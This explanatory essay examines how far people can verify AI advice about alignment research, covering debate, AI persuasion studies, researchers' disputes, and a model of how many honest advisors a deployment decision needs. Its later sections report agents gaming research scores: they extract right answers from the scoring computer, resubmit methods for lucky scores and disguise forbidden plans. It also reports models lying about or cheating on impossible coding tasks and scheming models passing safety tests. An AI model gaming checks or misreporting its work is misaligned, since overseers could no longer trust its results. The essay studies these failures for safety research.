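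Suppose Otto is the estimator and Nora has a sound argument of a thousand steps. He can also give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. The true figure is 100%, but she can't easily expose such a small error on any one step. The guarantee that a true claim can win therefore holds only if the honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion hardly changes when all the estimates are slightly off. An average of a thousand measurements can be stable, but a proof in which every step is essential is not. Chen, Kalai and Xi's way of checking a sample of judgements has a similar restriction.

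The estimator also needs about as much computing power as the prover. If Otto knew where the flaw was and Nora couldn't find it, he could steer the debate towards claims she had underrated.

### Being convinced without having checked

Judges in these experiments were at least trying to find the right answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instead measured how far a conversation changed people's minds. The study covered 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system or a human persuader, without knowing which.

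The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than they did. Most of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it stayed 4.1 points ahead. They matched the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and as slowly as they did. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

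The AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information it can provide. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (explaining 89% of the variation, compared with 75%). People could hardly tell how accurate a persuader was. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

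An asker who accepts an answer because it is convincing may not have checked it at all. If false claims convince people as often as true ones, δ equals c in the earlier formula, and the threshold δ/(c + δ) is one half. The honest advisors then need a majority, as they would if the asker had no check.

Nobody in this study argued the other side or paid people to spot false claims, so it doesn't measure how well they would judge a debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but those judges had an opponent's objections and verified quotations. A test helps the asker if it would probably have come out differently had the claim been false. Dividing by a proposed factor is such a test, and so is looking up a quotation when the claim is that the words appear in the text.

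Persuasion also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This later drop won't help an asker who has to decide on the day of the conversation.

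## Which advice about AI alignment can be checked?

AI companies have begun to use their own models for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In this work, the human researchers are the askers and the models are the advisors. The number of models that must be honest depends on how much of their work people can check, and researchers disagree about how much they can check.

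### Judging the work and doing it

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks that judging an idea or a claim is usually easier than coming up with it. *Lessons from Jan Leike*, a collection of quotations, quotes him as finding it "a lot easier" to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he imagines a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in that much code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it.

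Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed AI debate in 2018, wrote in 2022 that in virtually every field of practical research and development, verifying a result is much easier than producing it.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, denies that this holds in general. One of his examples, also from 2022, is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. The machine cools the air in front of it, but it uses air from the room to blow its waste heat outdoors, and warm air leaks in from outside to replace what it blows out. A buyer who stands in front of the machine feels a cold breeze and leaves a good review. Christiano disputed how much the leak reduces the cooling, but a buyer who doesn't know about the leak still won't discover it by feeling the breeze.

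Leike's code base example avoids this problem because the second model shows the person a particular bug to check. If the model reports that the code has no bugs, the person has nothing to confirm, as with other claims that something is absent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the alignment problem, went further than Wentworth in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thought an AI couldn't give people anything decisive, such as a plan that would stop anyone from ever building a dangerous superintelligence, that they could check before using. This was because a plan that powerful would work through long chains of effects in the real world, which people can't trace well enough to tell a good plan from a disastrous one. Christiano thought this was overconfident and conflicted with experience in almost every field of research.

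Yudkowsky's argument concerns a single decisive output, which Leike's plan doesn't need. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike says the immediate goal is only to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and can be trusted to do it well. Experts could still read and understand what such a model was doing. He argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model of equal ability can too.

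People rarely judge research by its content alone. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Police believe a suspect's long, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent so much detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because it could invent that detail. Similarly, a manager reviewing code may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that an employee hid on purpose, so it also matters whether the employee would hide one.

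Researchers often have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good work. They have less reason to think so about an AI system, so they need a better way to check its work to be equally confident in it. A commenter on *Automation collapse*, a post about automated safety research, wrote that nobody yet had a well-developed argument that people can recognise when such research is correct.

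### Alignment work with a score

Leike's optimism about alignment in 2026 rests partly on how much of the work can now be measured. For finished models, he thinks the best available measure is automated auditing. One AI system sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get the model to misbehave. A second AI system scores the transcript. By this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025. He reports that fairly simple changes to the training data reduced one kind of misbehaviour, agentic misalignment, to essentially zero.

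For research on how weak supervisors can train stronger models, he mentions a measure called performance gap recovered, or PGR. Suppose a weak model answers 60% of some questions correctly, and a strong model trained on the right answers gets 90%. Researchers then train the strong model on the weak model's answers instead, mistakes included, and it gets 81%. The PGR is

(81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 70%.

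Anyone with the models and the data can recompute PGR. But the calculation requires the right answer to every test question, while the research is meant to help with questions nobody knows the answers to. A commenter under Leike's essay doubted that PGR captures the hard part of the problem at all.

Leike also reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He counts automated alignment research as one of these tasks, but he thinks there are ways around the difficulty. Researchers could write a marking scheme and revise it until models find it hard to exploit. They could also let models try many ideas, keep the interesting results and have the models replicate those many times, though replication won't catch a mistake that every run shares.

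Another commenter objected that researchers can't isolate the fuzzy parts of a project and check only those. A model that writes an experiment makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to report. Leike replied that most of these judgements arguably don't matter much, and that people would still review the important results. He is probably right that choices like how to lay out the code don't matter much, but a decision to leave a few odd runs out of the analysis can be made just as quickly and can reverse the conclusion.

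### Experiments, proofs and just thinking about it

Carlsmith classifies research by the tools people have for evaluating it. The easiest work to evaluate aims to improve a clear number, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate because people have to decide what an experiment shows, but they can keep correcting their mistakes with new experiments and mathematical checks. He puts much of alignment research in this group, including studies of how models generalise from their training and what goes on inside them. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over biologists because they can inspect a model's internals and run experiments on it at the speed of a computer.

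The remaining kind is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. He also includes some alignment research, such as work on what an agent is, which dangers to expect and overall strategy. A case for deploying a model is partly conceptual too, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

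The classification depends on how people can evaluate a claim, not on how much thought went into producing it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

In the comments, a reader argued that this underrates the role of concepts in ordinary science. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. A strict empiricist would repeat both measurements, get both numbers again and conclude that biology is messy. The reader thought the lower number was actually the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two cells. Repeating the experiment would never reveal this mistake, because the measurement itself was accurate.

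Carlsmith answered that if an AI advisor proposed this explanation, people could probably test it by measuring drift and reabsorption separately in a laboratory. The reader accepted that an asker can usually verify a particular gap in an analysis once an advisor points it out. But the asker can't verify an advisor's claim that nothing is missing, and the reader had already encountered models that flattered their users by overlooking an obvious confusion.

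Carlsmith replied that capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more powerful, faces the same difficulty. A company that asks a model for a better network design can test the design it gets, but it can't tell whether the model could have suggested a better one. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem. This is somewhat reassuring, but missing a better design only leaves a company with a somewhat worse product, while missing a flaw in a safety argument may lead it to deploy a dangerous model.

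Carlsmith also suggests using work that can be checked to improve work that can't. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, choose readers who can't find them unaided, and measure whether AI assistance helps. They could hide recent results in string theory from a model and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to rediscover them. Or they could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to estimate how it will do on problems too hard to check.

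These experiments would show which supervision methods work on questions that somebody can already answer. The results may not carry over to questions that nobody can answer yet, because a model may behave differently on them. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, current models often seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual and writing tasks. If so, their advice tends to be worst on the questions where the asker is least able to tell that it is bad.

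### From test results to a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues ask what could go wrong if none of the AI agents doing the research is scheming to sabotage it. They examine a plan in which people use one generation of AI agents to assess the next. If the overall safety assessment shows a low enough risk, the new agents then assess their own successors, and people gradually hand over more of the research.

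The plan works only if every assessment is right. If each one independently has a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such error over ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. After such an error, the assessors may be scheming too.

Their argument starts from the scale between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Writing the code for an experiment is fairly crisp, while deciding what the result implies about a future model is fuzzy. Many tasks that look crisp include fuzzy ones. For example, an agent that searches for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to build a realistic situation, interpret what the model did and present the findings.

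They argue that the available safety tests are only proxies for how a system would behave when it could do serious harm, so a high score is reassuring only if the test predicts that behaviour.

Commenting on a summary of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, an engineer who verifies robots and other physical systems said that people can check more of this than the argument suggests. Such engineers list the kinds of situation that matter and measure how many the tests have covered. For a delivery robot, four kinds of weather, five kinds of road and six kinds of obstacle might give 120 situations. If the tests covered only 90 of them, an asker can easily see that. When a failure occurs in an unexpected situation, the engineers add that situation to the list. Measuring coverage makes one part of the judgement clear-cut, but the engineer accepts that the list may never be complete and that good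 coverage doesn't make a proxy relevant. It helps least with a system that behaves differently because someone is testing it.

Made-up numbers can illustrate how much a shared assumption can matter in Bowkis and colleagues' example of ten papers. An asker initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the next model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. The model passes all ten tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to 1 in 4,097, or about 0.02%.

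Now suppose that all ten tests depend on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model passes every test. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than in the previous case. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would barely change that. Evidence that reduced the theory's chance of being wrong from 10% to 1% would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.3%.

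One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' summary expects people to allow for such problems by giving less weight to AI-made research. Millions of AI papers might then change minds no more than thousands of human papers would, and the main harm would be wasted effort, with little false confidence. Sensible readers might plausibly do this, but they would have to discount by roughly the right amount. In the example, the ten papers provide as much evidence as about 3.3 independent ones. An asker who counts them as two will estimate a risk of 5.9%, which is too cautious, while one who counts them as five will estimate 0.8%, a third of the true figure.

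The right discount is hard to find because the shared assumption may have gone unnoticed. Another reader compared this with banking before the 2008 crisis, when analysts priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. Their mathematics was sound within that period, and more careful arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because they had chosen the wrong evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, as some safety engineers do. A diagram makes the known assumptions easier to argue about, though it can't include one that nobody has thought of.

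They also expect mistakes by AI researchers to be harder to spot than those by human researchers, partly because training selects for mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is taking a test. The paper doesn't measure how many hidden errors there are. Both reasons apply best to tasks on which reviewers are unreliable. On tasks that reviewers can judge well, the same training should improve the work.

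### Learning from mistakes

Other sciences have survived plenty of bad judgement. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They eventually gave up this idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such correction works well where ideas are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, people may discover that an assessment was overconfident by deploying a dangerous system, and they may not get a second attempt.

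Leike's experience supports a more hopeful view. Early models given a lot of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, cheated on coding tests and lied frequently. Developers noticed, changed the training and got better-behaved models within months. He expects many small improvements on the way to an automated alignment researcher, so people can adjust the safeguards with each new model. On this view, trial and error is safe as long as each model is only slightly more capable than the last and the mistakes stay small.

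People also have to be able to see the mistakes. Evan Hubinger, another researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people have so far faced the easy version of the problem, because they could verify that a model was misaligned. Leike agrees that current work is "on easy mode" and that many present methods will no longer work in the same way once people don't understand what the models are doing. He and Bowkis and colleagues disagree mainly about how far people can get in small steps before that happens. If a model becomes useful as a researcher well before it learns to hide its aims, there could be many safe mistakes to learn from, but there will be few if both happen at the same stage.

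### A decision that rests on five claims

Suppose a company's leaders have ten advisors, some human and some AI, and must decide whether to deploy a new model. The case for deployment consists of five claims:

1. The software around the model can't send data to any address outside an approved list, and there is a formal proof of this.
2. The model refused 988 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a standard test.
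3. A month of testing found no dangerous behaviour.
4. The tests measure what matters.
5. Taken together, the evidence puts the risk of serious harm below 1%.

The leaders can check the first claim by running a proof checker. An invalid proof fails the check even if all ten advisors lie, and one honest advisor who can write a valid proof is enough. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the leaders think it means. The leaders must also make sure that the software they install is the software the proof covers, which they can do by comparing hashes.

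The leaders check the second claim by running the test again. If the model's answers are partly random, two honest runs can easily differ by up to about one percentage point, so a second score of 98.2% is no reason for suspicion, but 90% is. Soundness again needs no honest advisors, while completeness needs one to supply the correct score and the settings that produced it. If the test takes too much computing to repeat, the leaders can hold a refereed dispute between advisors who report different scores, but then soundness needs one honest advisor too.

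The third claim is partly about what the testers did, and their logs can support that part. But the leaders want to know what the model will do. If it behaved well on 3,000 randomly chosen requests, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than one in 1,000. A model that handles a million requests a day could still misbehave nearly a thousand times daily. Even this limit assumes that real requests resemble the test requests and that the model can't distinguish between them.

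Here the leaders depend on an advisor that wants to find dangerous behaviour and can. If it finds some, it can give the leaders the exact request and settings to replay. If the replay shows the model misbehaving, the other nine advisors' votes can't change that result. Nor can they block a safe model with an invented transcript, because the replay won't reproduce the misbehaviour. One honest advisor is therefore enough if it is certain to find any danger. If each honest advisor has only a 50% chance of finding it, independently of the others, the leaders need five to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

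The leaders can't settle the fourth claim with a replay. An advisor who doubts the tests can offer some evidence, such as by training a small model to be dangerous and showing that it passes them. The other advisors can then say that the small model is nothing like the new one, and the leaders must go back to comparing opinions. Suppose there are ten advisors, each honest one is right 80% of the time, independently, and the dishonest ones all vote for the wrong answer. With seven honest advisors, a majority gives the right answer only 58% of the time, and the vote is tied another 28% of the time. The majority is right 80% of the time with eight honest advisors and 91% with nine, so leaders who want to be right at least 90% of the time need nine.

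Anyone can check the fifth claim's arithmetic, but the inputs are judgements about how likely each result would have been if the model were dangerous, and about which results share an assumption. It also assumes the fourth claim is true, so it needs at least as many honest advisors. Even ten honest advisors are too few if they all share a wrong assumption.

| Claim | How the leaders can check it | Honest advisors needed out of ten |
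|---|---|---|
| A proved property | Run the proof checker | None for soundness, one for completeness |
| A test score | Run the test again | None for soundness, one for completeness |
| No dangerous behaviour found | Replay any example an advisor finds | One that would certainly find it, or five with a 50% chance each |
| The tests measure what matters | Compare opinions | Nine, if each is independently right 80% of the time |
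| The combined estimate | Check the arithmetic, compare opinions on the rest | At least nine, and ten may not be enough |

If the leaders need all five claims before they deploy, the least checkable claim determines how many honest advisors they need. If eight of the ten advisors are honest, that is more than enough for the first three claims, so the two dishonest advisors have no reason to lie about those. They can instead lie about the fourth claim, where their two votes and the honest advisors' mistakes together produce a wrong majority or a tie one time in five.

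Better checks on the other claims don't change this. If the fourth claim has a 20% chance of being false and each of the first three has a 1% chance, the case has at least a 20% chance of containing a false claim. Making the first three certain would lower that chance by at most three percentage points.

The leaders could instead make the decision depend less on the fourth claim. They might deploy the model without the tools it would need to do serious harm, and rely more on the proof about the software around it. The model would be less useful, and somebody would still have to judge what harm it could do by persuading the people who read its answers. But that may be a narrower question than whether the model has good intentions, and honest advisors may be right about it more often. If they were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, eight honest advisors out of ten would give a correct majority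 99% of the time.

It is unclear how much alignment research resembles the first two claims. Leike says that decisions based on research taste, an experienced researcher's sense of what is worth pursuing, take up only a very small fraction of the time his team spends on alignment research. He also wrote in an April 2026 post on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. He gives no measurements for either statement, but both can be true, since a researcher can spend nearly the whole week running experiments and still need taste to judge the results.

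The company's leaders couldn't work out how many honest advisors they need from a measured share of working time. If the tests take six months and the discussion of whether they measure what matters takes one afternoon, the leaders still need nine honest advisors for that discussion.

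## What have checks of AI-produced alignment research found?

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents worked on alignment problems that have a score. The agents outscored human researchers both times, though both comparisons were uneven. Other agents worked on research questions that have no score, and the people who had originally studied those questions rejected the agents' papers.

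### Learning from a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supply the answers. They measured results with PGR, the measure Leike mentions, which runs from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as a model trained on the right answers). In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

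Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours over five days. They shared their results and code, and each started from a different vague suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight. They sent their predictions to a separate computer that held the right answers and returned the PGR. Their best method reached 0.97, and the whole effort cost about $18,000.

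The agents had much more working time than the two people. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on the test questions. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of 25 runs will be about four points above the method's true average. Luck of that size can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it can determine which of two similar methods scores higher.

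Trying the methods on other tasks is a better test. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at judging code.

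A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, gave an improvement of half a point, which could easily be noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method tested as one that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues also suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too simple.

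### How the agents gamed the score

In principle this score needs no honest agents. Nine liars who couldn't see the right answers could raise it only by predicting them correctly. But the agents found ways to do so that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer.
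- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model, because some models' programs were right more often.
- Some agents tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and trained the next model from it.
- Agents also extracted right answers from the scoring computer.

The last trick works because changing a single answer changes the PGR. Suppose there are 1,000 test questions, and the strong model could at best get 30 percentage points more of them right than its teacher. An agent changes one answer and resubmits. The PGR rises by a third of a percentage point if the new answer is right, and falls by as much if the old one was. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours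 of work.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but the shortcuts on mathematics and code had also passed a test on harder problems, presumably because those problems contained the same patterns. Testing on fresh data is the standard way to find out whether a method has merely adapted to its training examples, yet these methods passed when they should have failed. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chatbot replies for the main contest and recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

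It is easy to see that a method that always picks the most common answer reveals nothing about weak teachers. It is harder to rule out a hidden shortcut, and it takes judgement to decide whether a result about two small models applies to people who supervise systems cleverer than themselves. The PGR can't settle either question. So far, the researchers have understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them, which supports Leike's view that judging is easier than doing. But the researchers expect methods to become hard to verify if agents are rewarded only for the score.

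### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more practical job of training bad behaviour out of a model (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Every method got about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents weren't allowed to train the model on answers from a stronger model.

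The score combined three to five public benchmarks, or standard tests, for each kind of misbehaviour. For each benchmark it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which rewards methods that work on every benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the score is zero.

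| Misbehaviour | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
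| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

To guard against misleading gains, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they hid one benchmark for each misbehaviour from the agents. The top-scoring method improved the model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

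The separate behavioural audit used Petri, a tool for automated auditing of the kind that Leike describes. Trained models did better than untrained ones for almost every misbehaviour and conversation length. This is stronger evidence for these methods than the hidden benchmarks provide, because the researchers had used those benchmarks to choose which methods to audit but had not used Petri to choose anything.

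### People against agents

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven kinds, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see a score and try again. A second attempt helps a lot under a rule that gives zero when one benchmark fails to improve. For three of the seven kinds of misbehaviour, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck.

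Another thirty groups of agents started with a human idea, which they were free to drop later, and did about as well as thirty groups that chose their own direction. On problems like these, people may contribute more by building good tests than by suggesting methods.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour. The version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, in which one generation of agents works on the next. But this time the score came from Petri, so the 65% has less independent support than the results on the small models.

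### What a benchmark leaves open

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of work is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works, whereas other work relies on a fallible person's judgment. But only some of their own benchmarks use fixed rules. In others, a language model grades the answers, and it makes mistakes too.

The benchmarks can show that a small model now tells fewer lies on certain tests, but not that it will be honest in other uses or stay honest after further training, which the researchers didn't test. Somebody also has to choose which ten kinds of misbehaviour to study. A dangerous tendency that is new or has so far seemed too minor to measure has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve.

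The agents also had to describe each method in a short paper before they trained the model. The system then locked the text so that they couldn't revise it once they knew the result, much as a hash prevents an advisor from changing an earlier answer. Another AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that didn't match their description.

After the runs, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and identified cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three because of its misbehaviour, and none was the method the researchers reported.

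The true number could be higher, since the 39 cases are only those the monitor caught. If it caught half the cheating, there were 78 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, and the agents were copies of the same model, so the monitor may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Evaluators can measure dishonesty more directly by setting a task that nobody can complete, so that any claim of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models.

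OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model lied about impossible coding tasks 29% of the time in a test by Apollo, an outside evaluator. Two earlier models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, lied 7% and 10% of the time. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert action, so the result doesn't show that it lies 29% of the time in general.

The other result comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks. This counts attempts to cheat, while OpenAI's figure counts lies about the outcome, so the two percentages don't show which company's model is more honest. A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reproduces Anthropic's figures for five models, with and without an instruction not to cheat:

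| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All ten figures are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if Anthropic had scored 40 attempts for each. If so, the differences in the middle column are at most three attempts and could be chance. The instruction had a much larger effect on Opus 4.7, whose dishonest attempts would have fallen from 18 to five. But one in eight of its attempts was still dishonest after it had been told not to cheat.

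Misbehaviour is rarer on real tasks, most of which are possible. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's examples include making up research results. The rate was well above GPT-5.5's. At one in 400, an agent that carries out 2,000 tasks for a safety assessment would misbehave in this way about five times, and somebody would have to find out on which tasks.

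### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no benchmark. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. An agent tried to answer each question in a paper of its own. One or more of the original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then judged that paper as they would a conference submission.

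One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, have changed in character. Only the first has much to do with alignment. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own computing and further credit for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, without getting stuck in the endless loop of errors that nine of eleven collaborators had predicted in a survey. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but they gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

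Their objections were mostly about judgement. After a few of its ideas for detecting changed data failed, the TabPFN agent concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". As with the program that has 40 settings, a few failures don't show that nothing will work. The table shows some of the objections next to the final comments of an AI reviewer that each agent could use.

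| Paper | The original author's objection | The AI reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The five main character traits look hand-picked | The traits are the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The main measure may be circular | A fixed list of words may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| Personas | The text obscures what the agent did and found | One long passage argues with imaginary reviewers |
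| TabPFN | The conclusion goes far beyond the experiments | Six failed signals don't show that none would work |
| TabPFN | The paper adds little to earlier work | The results largely confirm what people already expected |

A program that reran the experiments would have caught none of these problems. The agents had supplied code to reproduce every result, and the numbers were probably right. An automatic check could have caught that both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, but shorter versions would have had the same flaws.

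As far as Kirgis and colleagues could tell from the records, the two agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. They started with exciting claims and gave them up when the experiments failed. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught this every time. In the sense used here, the two agents were honest advisors who gave poor advice. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

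More agents of the same kind might not have helped. When the researchers gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, it also made no original contribution and relied on experiments that were too small. It did find real data that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had mostly used artificial changes. It used its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. They have released the reviews and records so that others can judge, except for the detailed records of the paper that isn't public yet. The low scores don't seem to reflect only the reviewers' taste, because the AI reviewer found many of the same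 faults.

### How far can anyone trust the reviewers?

The AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, even after repeated revisions. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better design. This fits the view that judging research is easier than doing it, since the same model could recognise faults that it couldn't repair. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer of this kind could be used to train better researchers. But in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a model trained to win an AI judge's approval learned to fool the judge.

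Nobody knows yet whether the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The AI reviewer also listed its most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

Other AI reviewers disagreed with it. The agents could send drafts to three outside reviewing tools, and the most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early versions. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Reviews are less informative when an author can choose which one to quote, just as a fallible check is weaker when a liar can try many answers on it.

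Human reviewers disagree a great deal too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. These figures are consistent if each committee accepts about 25 papers in every 100 and both accept 12 or 13 of the same papers. Choosing at random, they would have both accepted about six, so their judgement was better than chance but far from reliable.

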